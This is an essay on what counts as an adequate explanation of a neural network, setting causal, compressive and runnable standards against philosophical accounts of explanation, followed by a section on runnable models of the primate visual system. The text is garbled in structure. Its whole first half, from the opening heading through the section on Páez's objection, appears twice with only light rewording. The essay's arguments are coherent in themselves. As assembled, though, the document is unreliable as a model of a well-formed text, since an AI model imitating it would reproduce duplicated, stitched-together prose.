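# What counts as an adequate explanation of a neural network: causality, compression and runnability

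## Three standards for explaining a neural network, and where they come from

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain how a neural network performs a task, such as sorting photographs or continuing a text, in terms of the computations inside it. Researchers have published many such explanations but do not agree on when one is good enough. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

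Three requirements recur in the debate. An explanation should identify real causes inside the network, be shorter or simpler than what it explains, and be complete enough to run as a program that produces the behaviour. It can meet any two of these requirements and fail the third. All three go back to older arguments about scientific explanation.

### What a trained network is

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small steps. Its input is a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image. These numbers pass through a series of layers, and each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products to a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. One common choice replaces negative totals with zero. For two inputs, such a unit computes

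max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

and the result is the unit's activation. The weights stay fixed once training is over, while the activations change with every input. Most language models use a design called the transformer, which also contains attention heads. At each position in a text, an attention head gathers information from other positions, in proportions that depend on the text itself.

A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the network's weights, adjusting them little by little to reduce its errors on a large set of examples. Designers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it.

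Researchers can read every weight in a neural network, record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly, and still not know how the network does its task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares their position to that of a physicist with perfect knowledge of every particle and force. Part of the difficulty is that the network is nonlinear. The effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others, so researchers can't work out each input's contribution separately and add them up, as they could in a linear system.

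One could still write out every multiplication and addition that leads from an input x to an output y. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y. It exists for every network and every input, but it is close to useless, because for a large model it runs to billions of lines and contains none of the concepts that the network has learned. They describe the gap using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation. The full trace covers the implementation, but researchers still lack the algorithm.

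Easily readable summaries have the opposite weakness. A picture of which words an attention head draws on is quick to understand, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that attention shows only where information may move. The picture doesn't show what that information is or whether the output depends on it.

### Philosophical accounts of explanation

Modern discussion of what an explanation is begins with Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who proposed in 1948 that to explain an event is to derive it from laws. The premises must be true, the event must follow from them by deduction, and at least one premise must be a law of nature that the deduction needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* uses Mars as an example. One can deduce where Mars will be on a later date from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars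 and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. The derivation explains the position by showing that it was to be expected.

The best-known objection, usually credited to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, concerns a flagpole. If the pole is ten metres high and the sun is at 45 degrees, we can use the law that light travels in straight lines to deduce that the shadow is ten metres long. This seems a fair explanation of the shadow's length. But we can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, the sun's angle and the same law. This second deduction meets all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, yet nobody would accept it as an explanation of the pole's height.

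In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward describes a cause as something one could change to change the outcome. Lengthening the flagpole would lengthen its shadow, but shortening the shadow with a second lamp would not change the pole. The same test separates causes from mere correlates. In an example from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, ice cream sales are higher on days with shark attacks, so a report of an attack is good evidence of high sales. But keeping the sharks away would not change sales, because hot weather increases both sales and attacks.

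Another group of philosophers, often called the new mechanists, holds that an explanation of a phenomenon must describe the parts that produce it, what those parts do and how they are organised. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) gives the example of protein synthesis. The parts include ribosomes and messenger RNA, the activities include the RNA binding to the ribosome, and the explanation has to run from the start of the process to the finished protein without gaps.

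Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study large networks the way biologists study organisms. Their main case is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team traced a circuit (a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour) that detects curves. It spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but the team could describe it in a few sentences. Simple edge filters combine into lines and rough curves, and those combine into curves. One of the researchers then set the weights of a replica by hand from that description, and the replica responded to the same images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook count this as a severe test, because a wrong account would probably have produced a replica that behaved differently.

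Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher argued instead that science explains by unifying. Friedman's example was the kinetic theory of gases. Once physicists suppose that a gas consists of molecules that obey Newton's mechanics, they can derive the relation between pressure and volume, the rate at which gases diffuse and several other regularities, so they have fewer independent facts to accept. In Kitcher's version, the fewer patterns of argument a science needs to derive its results, the more it explains.

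In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) applies a related idea to people rather than theories, arguing that one person understands a subject better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. For example, someone who has to remember a long string of alternating 0s and 1s stores only the rule and the starting digit. Wilkenfeld also describes a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam and would have been stuck if he had forgotten a single step. A logician remembers a few principles and uses them to reconstruct the proof when needed.

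Wilkenfeld measures compression by minimum description length, the sum

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the length of a general hypothesis H, and L(D | H) is the length of whatever one must add to recover the data D once H is known. Written out literally, a thousand alternating digits take a thousand bits. The rule takes far fewer and leaves nothing over.

Compression alone does not seem to be enough, though. A zip file is shorter than the document it encodes, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that it gives anyone a better understanding of the document. Wilkenfeld would reply that a compression counts only if a person can rebuild the information from it. That is reasonable, but it adds a requirement about human minds, which we can't check by counting bits.

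### The standards and the tests

An explanation of a network always explains some target behaviour, meaning a property of the network on a stated set of inputs. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) starts from this premise. One can hope to answer "How does the network recognise cats in ordinary photographs?", but "How does the network work?" is too loose to have an answer that anyone could check.

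The causal standard requires an explanation to identify factors inside the network and correctly predict how changing them would change the target behaviour. It applies Woodward's account of causation to the parts that mechanists describe. The compressive standard requires the explanation to be shorter or simpler than the network or the behaviour. It draws on unificationist accounts of explanation and on Wilkenfeld's work. The runnable standard requires the explanation to be detailed enough to run on new inputs and produce the behaviour. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the term for models of the brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a runnable explanation to be pseudocode that a programmer could in principle turn into a working program.

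A runnable explanation keeps the appeal of Hempel and Oppenheim's model, since the outcome follows from the stated conditions and the reader does not have to take any step on trust. It also has the flagpole problem, because a program that produces the right output may not produce it the way the network does.

Suppose one program computes x² − y² and another computes (x + y)(x − y). For x = 5 and y = 3, the first subtracts 9 from 25 and the second multiplies 8 by 2. Both return 16, and they agree on every other pair of numbers. But if we set the first intermediate value in each program (25 and 8) to zero, the first returns −9 and the second returns 0. This difference matters for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what a network does internally. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where only the outputs agree, from explanatory faithfulness, where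 the explanation's intermediate values also match the network's activations, layer by layer.

Most tests of the causal standard are interventions, in which a researcher sets an internal value by hand and observes what follows. An ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces an internal value computed on one input with the value computed on another. Zeroing a component can push a network into a state that no real input would produce, so any damage that follows is hard to interpret. Interchange interventions are less prone to this problem because they insert values the network itself has produced.

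Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents some property, and these criteria show how the tests fit together. Suppose the property is the presence of a cat. First, the activations must carry the information, so that a simple classifier trained on them can tell whether there was a cat in the picture. Second, the network must use the information, so that ablating it makes performance worse. Third, it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the picture, so that patching the values from a cat photograph into a run on a dog photograph should make the network more likely to answer "cat". A classifier's success meets only the first criterion, because it doesn't show that the network uses the information. A simple causal model is called a causal abstraction of a network when the two agree across all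 matched interventions.

None of the three standards guarantees that an explanation is intelligible, meaning that a person can understand it and reason with it. A program of ten thousand lines may be causally accurate, far shorter than the network and fully runnable, and still be impossible for anyone to understand.

An explanation that meets one standard may not meet the others. For example, a network's file of weights, offered as an explanation, can be run and contains every internal cause of the output, but it doesn't compress the network at all.

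Suppose a researcher finds a unit that is active on photographs of cats, and the network stops answering "cat" when the researcher ablates it. The label "detects cats" is very short and picks out a real cause, but nobody can run it. It doesn't describe how pixels lead to the unit's activation, and it gives no definite prediction for a lynx, a cartoon cat or a cat seen from behind.

Finally, engineers often train a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. The small network runs, is much shorter than the large one, and may give the same answers on the inputs they have tried. But it may reach those answers differently, using the texture of fur where the large network uses the shape of ears. Engineers would then learn nothing about the original by ablating the fur units in the copy. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc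 Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, similarly argue that a network trained to predict natural phenomena can track the outcomes closely without sharing the structure that produces them.

### Valid explanations and better ones

Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed defining a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability as one that is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

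A "model-level" explanation concerns the network itself, not the larger software system around it. A language model returns a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. A chatbot adds a method for choosing the next one from these probabilities, and perhaps search tools or a written chain of reasoning. An explanation of a chatbot's answer that relies on its written reasoning is system-level, so it falls outside the definition.

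An ontic explanation refers only to things that really exist in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's counterexample is the claim that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This has a proper causal sequence but isn't ontic, because the aether doesn't exist. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" cites a law but skips the steps, which are that the heated atoms vibrate harder and so sit further apart. A falsifiable explanation yields predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

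An explanation must meet all four of these conditions to be valid. Virtues come in degrees and help in choosing among valid explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), lists several virtues, including simplicity. Of the three standards, the definition makes only the causal one a condition. The full trace of a network's arithmetic seems to meet all four conditions, so it would count as valid even though it is a very bad explanation. The definition in *From Approximation to Emergence* requires prediction on new examples and testability by intervention, but it also sets no limit on length.

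In practice even the causal standard is, like a virtue, a matter of degree. An explanation is faithful "to the extent" that its intermediate values match the network's, and no one has set how close the match must be. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) accept this openly in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, where they divide the quality of an explanation into faithfulness and complexity and treat the search for a good one as a constrained optimisation problem.

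The ontic condition is the hardest of the four to check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network which generalises well contains a single ideal explanation of its own behaviour that researchers can extract. They argue that if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer and survives interventions, it would be a strange coincidence for it to be badly wrong. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) think the right way to divide a network into parts depends on what a researcher wants to do, and they reject the idea of one true division. They compare this to biology, where researchers study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these is the real level.

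Some technical evidence supports them. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, re-describe a network's activations as combinations of a few features, each meant to stand for one property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that these features are not a unique decomposition of the network's activity. The argument from success gives a reason to think that a well-tested explanation is roughly right, but it does not rule out a second explanation, in different terms, that passes the same tests.

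### Páez's objection

All of this assumes that ideas about explanation from the natural sciences apply to networks. Erasmus and colleagues defend a strong version of that assumption. One can list a network's weights, connections and input values, add the rule that the network outputs the most probable class, and deduce the classification, as Hempel and Oppenheim required of an explanation. They argue that this is still an explanation, even though the network's complexity may make it harder to understand.

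The philosopher Andrés Páez denies this in *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI). A law of nature must be general, and Hempel himself ruled out statements that merely sum up a finite set of particular facts. A list of weights is such a summary. Of the causal accounts, Wesley Salmon's, which Erasmus and colleagues also use, requires processes that carry a physical mark through space and time, and the new mechanists' requires parts with a physical location. But the signals passed between a network's layers are numbers. The computer chips do contain physical processes, but Páez sees no way to match them to the mathematical steps. He therefore considers talk of causes inside a network only an analogy.

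He adds that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many settings would predict equally well. This seems to me his weakest argument. It shows at most that training data may not single out one setting of the weights, and anyone who has the file can still read the setting that this network has.

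## Three standards for explaining a neural network, and where they come from

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain how a neural network performs a task, such as sorting photographs or continuing a text, in terms of the computations inside it. Researchers have published many such explanations, but they do not agree on when one is good enough. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

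Three requirements recur in the debate. An explanation should identify real causes inside the network, be shorter or simpler than what it explains, and be complete enough to run as a program that produces the behaviour. Each requirement draws on older arguments about scientific explanation, and an explanation can meet any two without meeting the third.

### What a trained network is

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small steps. Its input is a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image. These numbers pass through a series of layers, and each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products to a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. One common choice replaces negative totals with zero. For two inputs, such a unit computes

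max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

and the result is the unit's activation. The weights stay fixed once training is over, while the activations change with every input. Most language models use a design called the transformer, which also contains attention heads. At each position in a text, an attention head gathers information from other positions, in proportions that depend on the text itself.

A training procedure sets the weights, adjusting them little by little to reduce the network's errors on a large set of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that designers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

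Researchers can read every weight in a network, record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly, and still not know how the network does its task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares their position to that of a physicist with perfect knowledge of every particle and force. Part of the difficulty is that networks are nonlinear. In a linear system, one can work out what each input contributes and add up the results, but in a nonlinear system the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others, so no input has a separate contribution to measure.

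One could write out every multiplication and addition that leads from an input x to an output y. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y. It exists for every network and every input, but it is close to useless, because for a large model it runs to billions of lines and contains none of the concepts the network has learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe what is missing by drawing on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation. The full trace covers the implementation, but researchers lack the algorithm.

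Easily readable summaries have the opposite weakness. A picture of which words an attention head draws on is quick to grasp, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that attention indicates only where information may travel, not what the information is or whether the output depends on it.

### Philosophical accounts of explanation

Modern discussion of what an explanation is begins with Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. In 1948 they proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of deducing the future position of Mars from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. The deduction explains the position by showing that it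 was to be expected.

The best-known objection, usually credited to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, concerns a flagpole. If the pole is ten metres high and the sun is at 45 degrees, we can use the law that light travels in straight lines to deduce that the shadow is ten metres long. That seems a fair explanation of the shadow's length. But we can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, the sun's angle and the same law. This second deduction meets all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, yet nobody would accept it as the reason for the pole's height.

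In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward defines a cause as something one could change in order to change the outcome. In the flagpole case, lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with an extra lamp doesn't change the pole, so the pole's height is the cause. The same test separates causes from mere correlates. In an example from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, ice cream sales are higher on days with shark attacks because hot weather increases both. A report of an attack is therefore good evidence of high sales, but keeping the sharks away wouldn't affect sales.

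Another group of philosophers, often called the new mechanists, holds that an explanation of a phenomenon must describe the parts that produce it, what those parts do and how they fit together. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) gives the example of protein synthesis. The parts include ribosomes and messenger RNA, and their activities include the RNA binding to the ribosome. The explanation has to run from the start of the process to the finished protein without gaps.

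Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study large networks as biologists study organisms. Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team traced a circuit that detects curves. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. This one spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but the team could describe it in a few sentences. Simple edge filters combine into detectors for lines and rough curves, which combine into curve detectors. One of the researchers then used that description to set the weights of a replica by hand, and the replica responded to the same images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook count this as a severe test, because a wrong account of the circuit would probably have produced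 a replica that behaved differently.

Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher argued that science explains by unifying. Friedman's example was the kinetic theory of gases, in which physicists suppose that a gas consists of molecules that obey Newton's mechanics. From this they can derive the relation between pressure and volume, the rate at which gases diffuse and several other regularities, so they have fewer independent facts to accept. Kitcher developed the idea in terms of patterns of argument. In his version, the fewer patterns a science needs to derive its results, the more it explains.

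In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) applies a related idea to people rather than theories. Wilkenfeld argues that one person understands a subject better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. For example, someone who has to remember a long string of alternating 0s and 1s stores the rule and the starting digit rather than every digit. Wilkenfeld also describes a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step, whereas a logician remembers a few principles and rebuilds the proof from them when needed.

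Wilkenfeld measures compression by minimum description length, the sum

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the length of a general hypothesis H, and L(D | H) is the length of whatever one must add to recover the data D once H is known. Written out literally, a thousand alternating digits take a thousand bits. The rule takes far fewer and leaves nothing over.

But compression alone does not seem to be enough. A zip file is shorter than the document it encodes, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that it gives anyone a better understanding of the document. Wilkenfeld answers that a compression counts only if a person can rebuild the information from it. That is reasonable, but it adds a requirement about human minds, which we can't check by counting bits.

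### The standards and the tests

An explanation of a network always explains some target behaviour, meaning a property of the network on a stated set of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning, starts from this idea. We can hope to answer "How does the network recognise cats in ordinary photographs?", but "How does the network work?" is too vague to have an answer that anyone could check.

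The causal standard requires an explanation to identify factors inside the network and correctly predict how changing them would change the target behaviour. It applies Woodward's idea of a cause to the parts in mechanists' explanations. The compressive standard, which comes from unificationist accounts of explanation and from Wilkenfeld's work, requires the explanation to be shorter or simpler than the network or the behaviour. The runnable standard requires the explanation to be detailed enough that someone can run it on new inputs and obtain the behaviour. The term "runnable" comes from Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, who wrote about models in neuroscience. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a runnable explanation is pseudocode that a programmer could, at least in principle, turn into a working program.

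A runnable explanation shares the appeal of Hempel and Oppenheim's model, since the outcome follows from the stated conditions and the reader does not have to take any step on trust. It also shares the model's flagpole problem, because a program can produce the right output without computing it the way the network does.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what a network does internally. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where only the outputs agree, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate values also match the network's activations, layer by layer. For example, suppose one program computes x² − y² and another computes (x + y)(x − y). For x = 5 and y = 3, the first subtracts 9 from 25 and the second multiplies 8 by 2. Both return 16, and they agree on every other pair of numbers. An explanation that described one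 program as the other would get every output right but the intermediate steps wrong. The difference shows up if the first intermediate value in each program, the 25 or the 8, is set to zero, because the first program then returns −9 and the second returns 0.

Most tests of the causal standard are interventions, in which a researcher sets an internal value by hand and observes what follows. An ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, runs the network on one input but replaces an internal value with the one it takes on another input. Zeroing a component can push a network into a state that no real input would produce, which makes any resulting damage hard to interpret. Interchange interventions are less prone to this problem because they insert only values the network has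 itself produced.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding combines these tests in three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents some property, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt them. First, the activations must carry information about the property, such as whether a picture contains a cat, so that a simple classifier trained on them can detect it. Second, the network must use that information, which a successful classifier alone doesn't show, so ablating it should make performance worse. Third, it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the picture, so patching the values from a cat photograph into a run on a dog photograph should make the network more likely to answer "cat". Researchers call a simple causal model a causal abstraction of a network when the two agree across all matched interventions.

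An explanation is intelligible if a person can understand it and reason with it. None of the three standards guarantees this. A program of ten thousand lines may be causally accurate, far shorter than the network and fully runnable, and still be impossible for anyone to understand.

An explanation can meet some of these standards without meeting the others. For example, if we offer a network's file of weights as an explanation of the network, we can run it and it contains every internal cause of the output, but it compresses nothing.

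Suppose a researcher finds a unit that is active on photographs of cats, ablates it, and sees the network stop outputting "cat". The label "detects cats" is very short and identifies a real cause, but nobody can run it. It doesn't explain how pixels lead to the unit's activation, and it gives no definite prediction for a lynx, a cartoon cat or a cat seen from behind.

Engineers often train a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The small network runs, is much shorter than the large one, and may give the same answers on the inputs they have tried. But it may reach those answers differently, for example by identifying an animal from the texture of its fur where the large network uses the shape of its ears. Ablating the small network's fur units would then reveal nothing about the large one. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and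 the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, similarly argue that a network scientists train to predict a natural phenomenon need not share the structure that produces the outcomes, however closely it tracks them.

### Valid explanations and better ones

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose defining a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability as one that is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

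"Model-level" means that the explanation is about the network itself, not the larger software system around it. A language model itself returns a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. A chatbot adds a method for choosing among them, and may also add search tools or a written chain of reasoning. An explanation of a chatbot's answer that relies on this written reasoning is system-level, so it falls outside the definition.

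An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give an example that fails this standard, in which a pen falls off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. The causal sequence is proper, but the aether doesn't exist. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" cites a law but skips the steps, which are that the heated atoms vibrate harder and so sit further apart. A falsifiable explanation yields predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

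A valid explanation must meet all four conditions. Virtues, such as simplicity, come in degrees and help in choosing among valid explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss them in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). Of the three standards, only the causal one is a condition here. The definition sets no limit on length, so the full trace of a network's arithmetic seems to qualify as a valid explanation, though a very bad one. The definition in *From Approximation to Emergence* requires prediction on new examples and testability by intervention, but it doesn't limit length either.

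In practice, even the causal standard is a virtue that an explanation can have to a greater or lesser degree. Explanatory faithfulness depends on how closely the explanation's intermediate values match the network's, and no one has established how close they must be. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its framework by dividing the quality of an explanation into faithfulness and complexity and treating the search for a good explanation as a constrained optimisation problem.

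The ontic condition is the hardest of the four to check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network which generalises well contains a single ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. They argue that if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer and survives interventions, it would be a strange coincidence for it to be badly wrong. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) think the right way to divide a network into parts depends on what a researcher wants to do, and they reject the idea that one division is the true one. Biologists likewise study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these is the real level.

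Some technical evidence supports them. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, re-describe a network's activations as combinations of a few features, each meant to stand for one property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that such features are not the only way to decompose the network's activity. The argument from success gives a reason to think that a well-tested explanation is roughly right, but it does not rule out a rival explanation that uses different terms and passes the same tests.

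### Páez's objection

All of this assumes that ideas about explanation from the natural sciences apply to neural networks. Erasmus and colleagues defend a strong form of this assumption. One can deduce a network's classification of an input from its weights, its connections, the input's values and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class, as Hempel and Oppenheim required of an explanation. They argue that complexity may make such an explanation harder to understand, but that it is still an explanation.

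The philosopher Andrés Páez denies this in *Axe the X in XAI* ("XAI" means explainable AI). A law of nature must be general, and Hempel himself ruled out statements that only sum up a finite set of particular facts, as a list of weights does. Páez thinks the causal accounts fail too. The one that Erasmus and colleagues take from Wesley Salmon requires processes that carry a physical mark through space and time, and the new mechanists require parts with a physical location. The layers of a network pass only numbers to each other. The computer chips do contain physical processes, but Páez sees no way to match them to the mathematical steps, and concludes that talk of causes inside a network is only an analogy.

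Páez adds that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different settings would predict equally well. This argument is weak, because anyone who has the file can read this particular network's weights, even though the training data may not single them out. His point about laws is much stronger, and few people in mechanistic interpretability would contest it, since they rarely claim to have found laws. His point about causes depends on the account of causation. It counts against applying Salmon's account to networks, but Woodward's requires only that changing one thing would change another, and researchers can test this by changing an activation and watching the output. Páez concedes that an account like Woodward's would suit networks better, but he criticizes current counterfactual methods, which typically alter one input at a time and show how to change an output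 without showing why it changes.

Páez himself proposes giving up the word "explanation" and aiming for "understandable AI". He thinks people show that they understand a system by what they can do with it, such as predicting its behaviour, repairing it or working out what would have happened in a different case. A simplified model of a network, such as a short decision tree fitted to its outputs, can provide this understanding if it is true enough for the purpose, even though it is never strictly true of the network. On this point he relies on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a completely faithful explanation would be the original model itself. Her claim does not hold in general, because the rule for the alternating digits is both short and exact. Only experiments can settle whether trained networks contain regularities of that sort.

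Páez's view has the advantage of making intelligibility testable, but the results so far are discouraging. He cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which a system gave people advice with different kinds of explanation. Those who saw only counterfactuals ("had this factor been different, the advice would have changed") did no better than those who saw no explanation. Those who saw rules became better at naming the factor behind a piece of advice, but no better at predicting the system's advice in new situations.

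His proposal gives up the causal standard on inputs that nobody has tried, where that standard is most useful. Kästner and Crook describe the image model CLIP, which would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this, and a decision tree fitted to CLIP's answers on ordinary photographs would not have revealed it either. The behaviour made sense once researchers looked inside CLIP and found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

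## Models of the visual system: the demand that an explanation can be run

The demand that an explanation can be run comes from a dispute in neuroscience about whether artificial networks explain how primates see. The dispute is about the ventral visual pathway, a chain of brain areas that processes signals from the eye so that the animal can recognise objects. The early area V1 responds mainly to edges. Signals then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where the pattern of firing reveals fairly directly which object the animal is looking at.

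In the 2010s, researchers trained deep convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Although the training used no brain recordings, weighted sums of the networks' activations predicted the firing of neurons in monkeys better than any earlier model had. Critics answered that predicting the neurons' firing did not explain it.

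### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver had proposed a way to draw this line in 2011, in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. Under their model-to-mechanism mapping constraint, or 3M, a model explains a phenomenon only if

(a) its variables correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and

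(b) the dependencies it posits among those variables correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components.

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the firing of a nerve cell illustrate the difference between predicting a system's behavior and describing its mechanism. They fitted the equations closely to voltage changes in the squid's giant axon. But the equations contain terms for "activation" and "inactivation" that don't refer to any particular part of the cell, and Craver has argued that the model is therefore not fully mechanistic. All sides accept the model as mechanistic if those terms are read as standing for subunits of ion channels, even though this reading changes none of its predictions.

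In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) argue that a unit in an artificial network can correspond to a neuron, as 3M requires, at the level of description experimenters commonly use. Artificial units don't produce electrical spikes as neurons do, and they don't divide into excitatory and inhibitory types, but experimenters ignore most of these details too. They commonly record a neuron's average firing rate and describe the neuron as adding up weighted inputs and applying a simple nonlinear function, which is also the formula for an artificial unit.

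### Why the model has to run

Cao and Yamins argue that a model may leave out any detail as long as it remains a "predictively adequate runnable abstraction". It must still perform the task when run on the kind of input the real system receives, which for vision means pixels.

The inputs must also be new. A table of 10,000 photographs and a monkey's response to each would reproduce the data perfectly, but it would have no entry for a new photograph. A model that predicts the responses to new photographs has to capture something about how the responses arise.

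Researchers have compared the networks with "ideal observer" models, which receive the correct category of each object and so solve the task perfectly. These models can't run on a photograph's pixels alone, because someone has to supply the categories. They also predict the firing of IT neurons substantially worse than the networks do, which Cao and Yamins take as evidence that runnability is a real constraint.

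A model with a single variable for each brain area fails for a different reason. Diagrams of brain connectivity often show V4 as one box, which is enough for some purposes. But if a model represents V4 only by its overall level of activity, a cat and a teapot might produce the same level, and no later stage could tell them apart. To recognise objects from pixels, the model needs many units in each area that can vary separately.

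Running a model can show whether it leaves out too much detail. Cao and Yamins think the best level of description is the least detailed one that still predicts the behaviour, and that we can't find it by reasoning alone because more details may matter than we would guess. The best level also depends on which behaviour we want to predict. A model that matches a monkey's average accuracy may be too coarse to predict which photographs the monkey gets wrong.

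### Comparing one brain with another

Even a model that runs well may be hard to match to the visual system, because the visual system differs from monkey to monkey. A neuron in one animal usually has no exact counterpart in another. Cao and Yamins therefore require a model to match an animal in the same way that neuroscientists match two animals of the same species. They call this transform similarity.

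For areas such as V4 and IT, neuroscientists often assume a linear map. If S is the source animal and T the target, the response of neuron i in T to an image x is

nᵢᵀ(x) = Σⱼ aⱼᵢ nⱼˢ(x)

where the sum runs over all the neurons j in the same area of S, and each aⱼᵢ is a constant. For example, a neuron in T might always fire at 0.7 times the rate of one neuron in S plus 0.3 times the rate of another. The weights can differ from neuron to neuron, but they must stay the same for every image. To test a network, one puts the units of one of its layers in the place of animal S.

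A linear map is a compromise. One-to-one matching is too strict for areas that depend heavily on experience, while a very flexible map could do much of the visual processing itself and make almost any model look right. Some evidence suggests that linear maps fall between these extremes. Under a linear map, V4 in one monkey resembles V4 in another much more closely than it resembles IT in the same monkey. Cao and Yamins treat the choice as provisional and would replace it with whatever map the data require.

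Cao and Yamins call 3M with these two additions 3M++, and they argue that deep convolutional networks broadly satisfy it. The later layers of these networks predict about half the variance in IT responses, a correlation of about 0.7. Responses in one monkey's IT predict those in another's with a correlation of only about 0.8, so a model shouldn't be expected to reach 1. Allowing for this, Cao and Yamins say the networks predict about 87% of the variance, though the two correlations they give imply closer to 77%. Intermediate layers predict V4 best, and early layers best match the early visual areas.

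Yamins and Cao later tested the choice of map with Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and other colleagues in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025). They began with a population of artificial networks, where they could record every unit. The networks shared a design and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. If linear maps are right for comparing individuals, they should work well here, but in the middle layers they predicted one network's activations from another's only moderately well.

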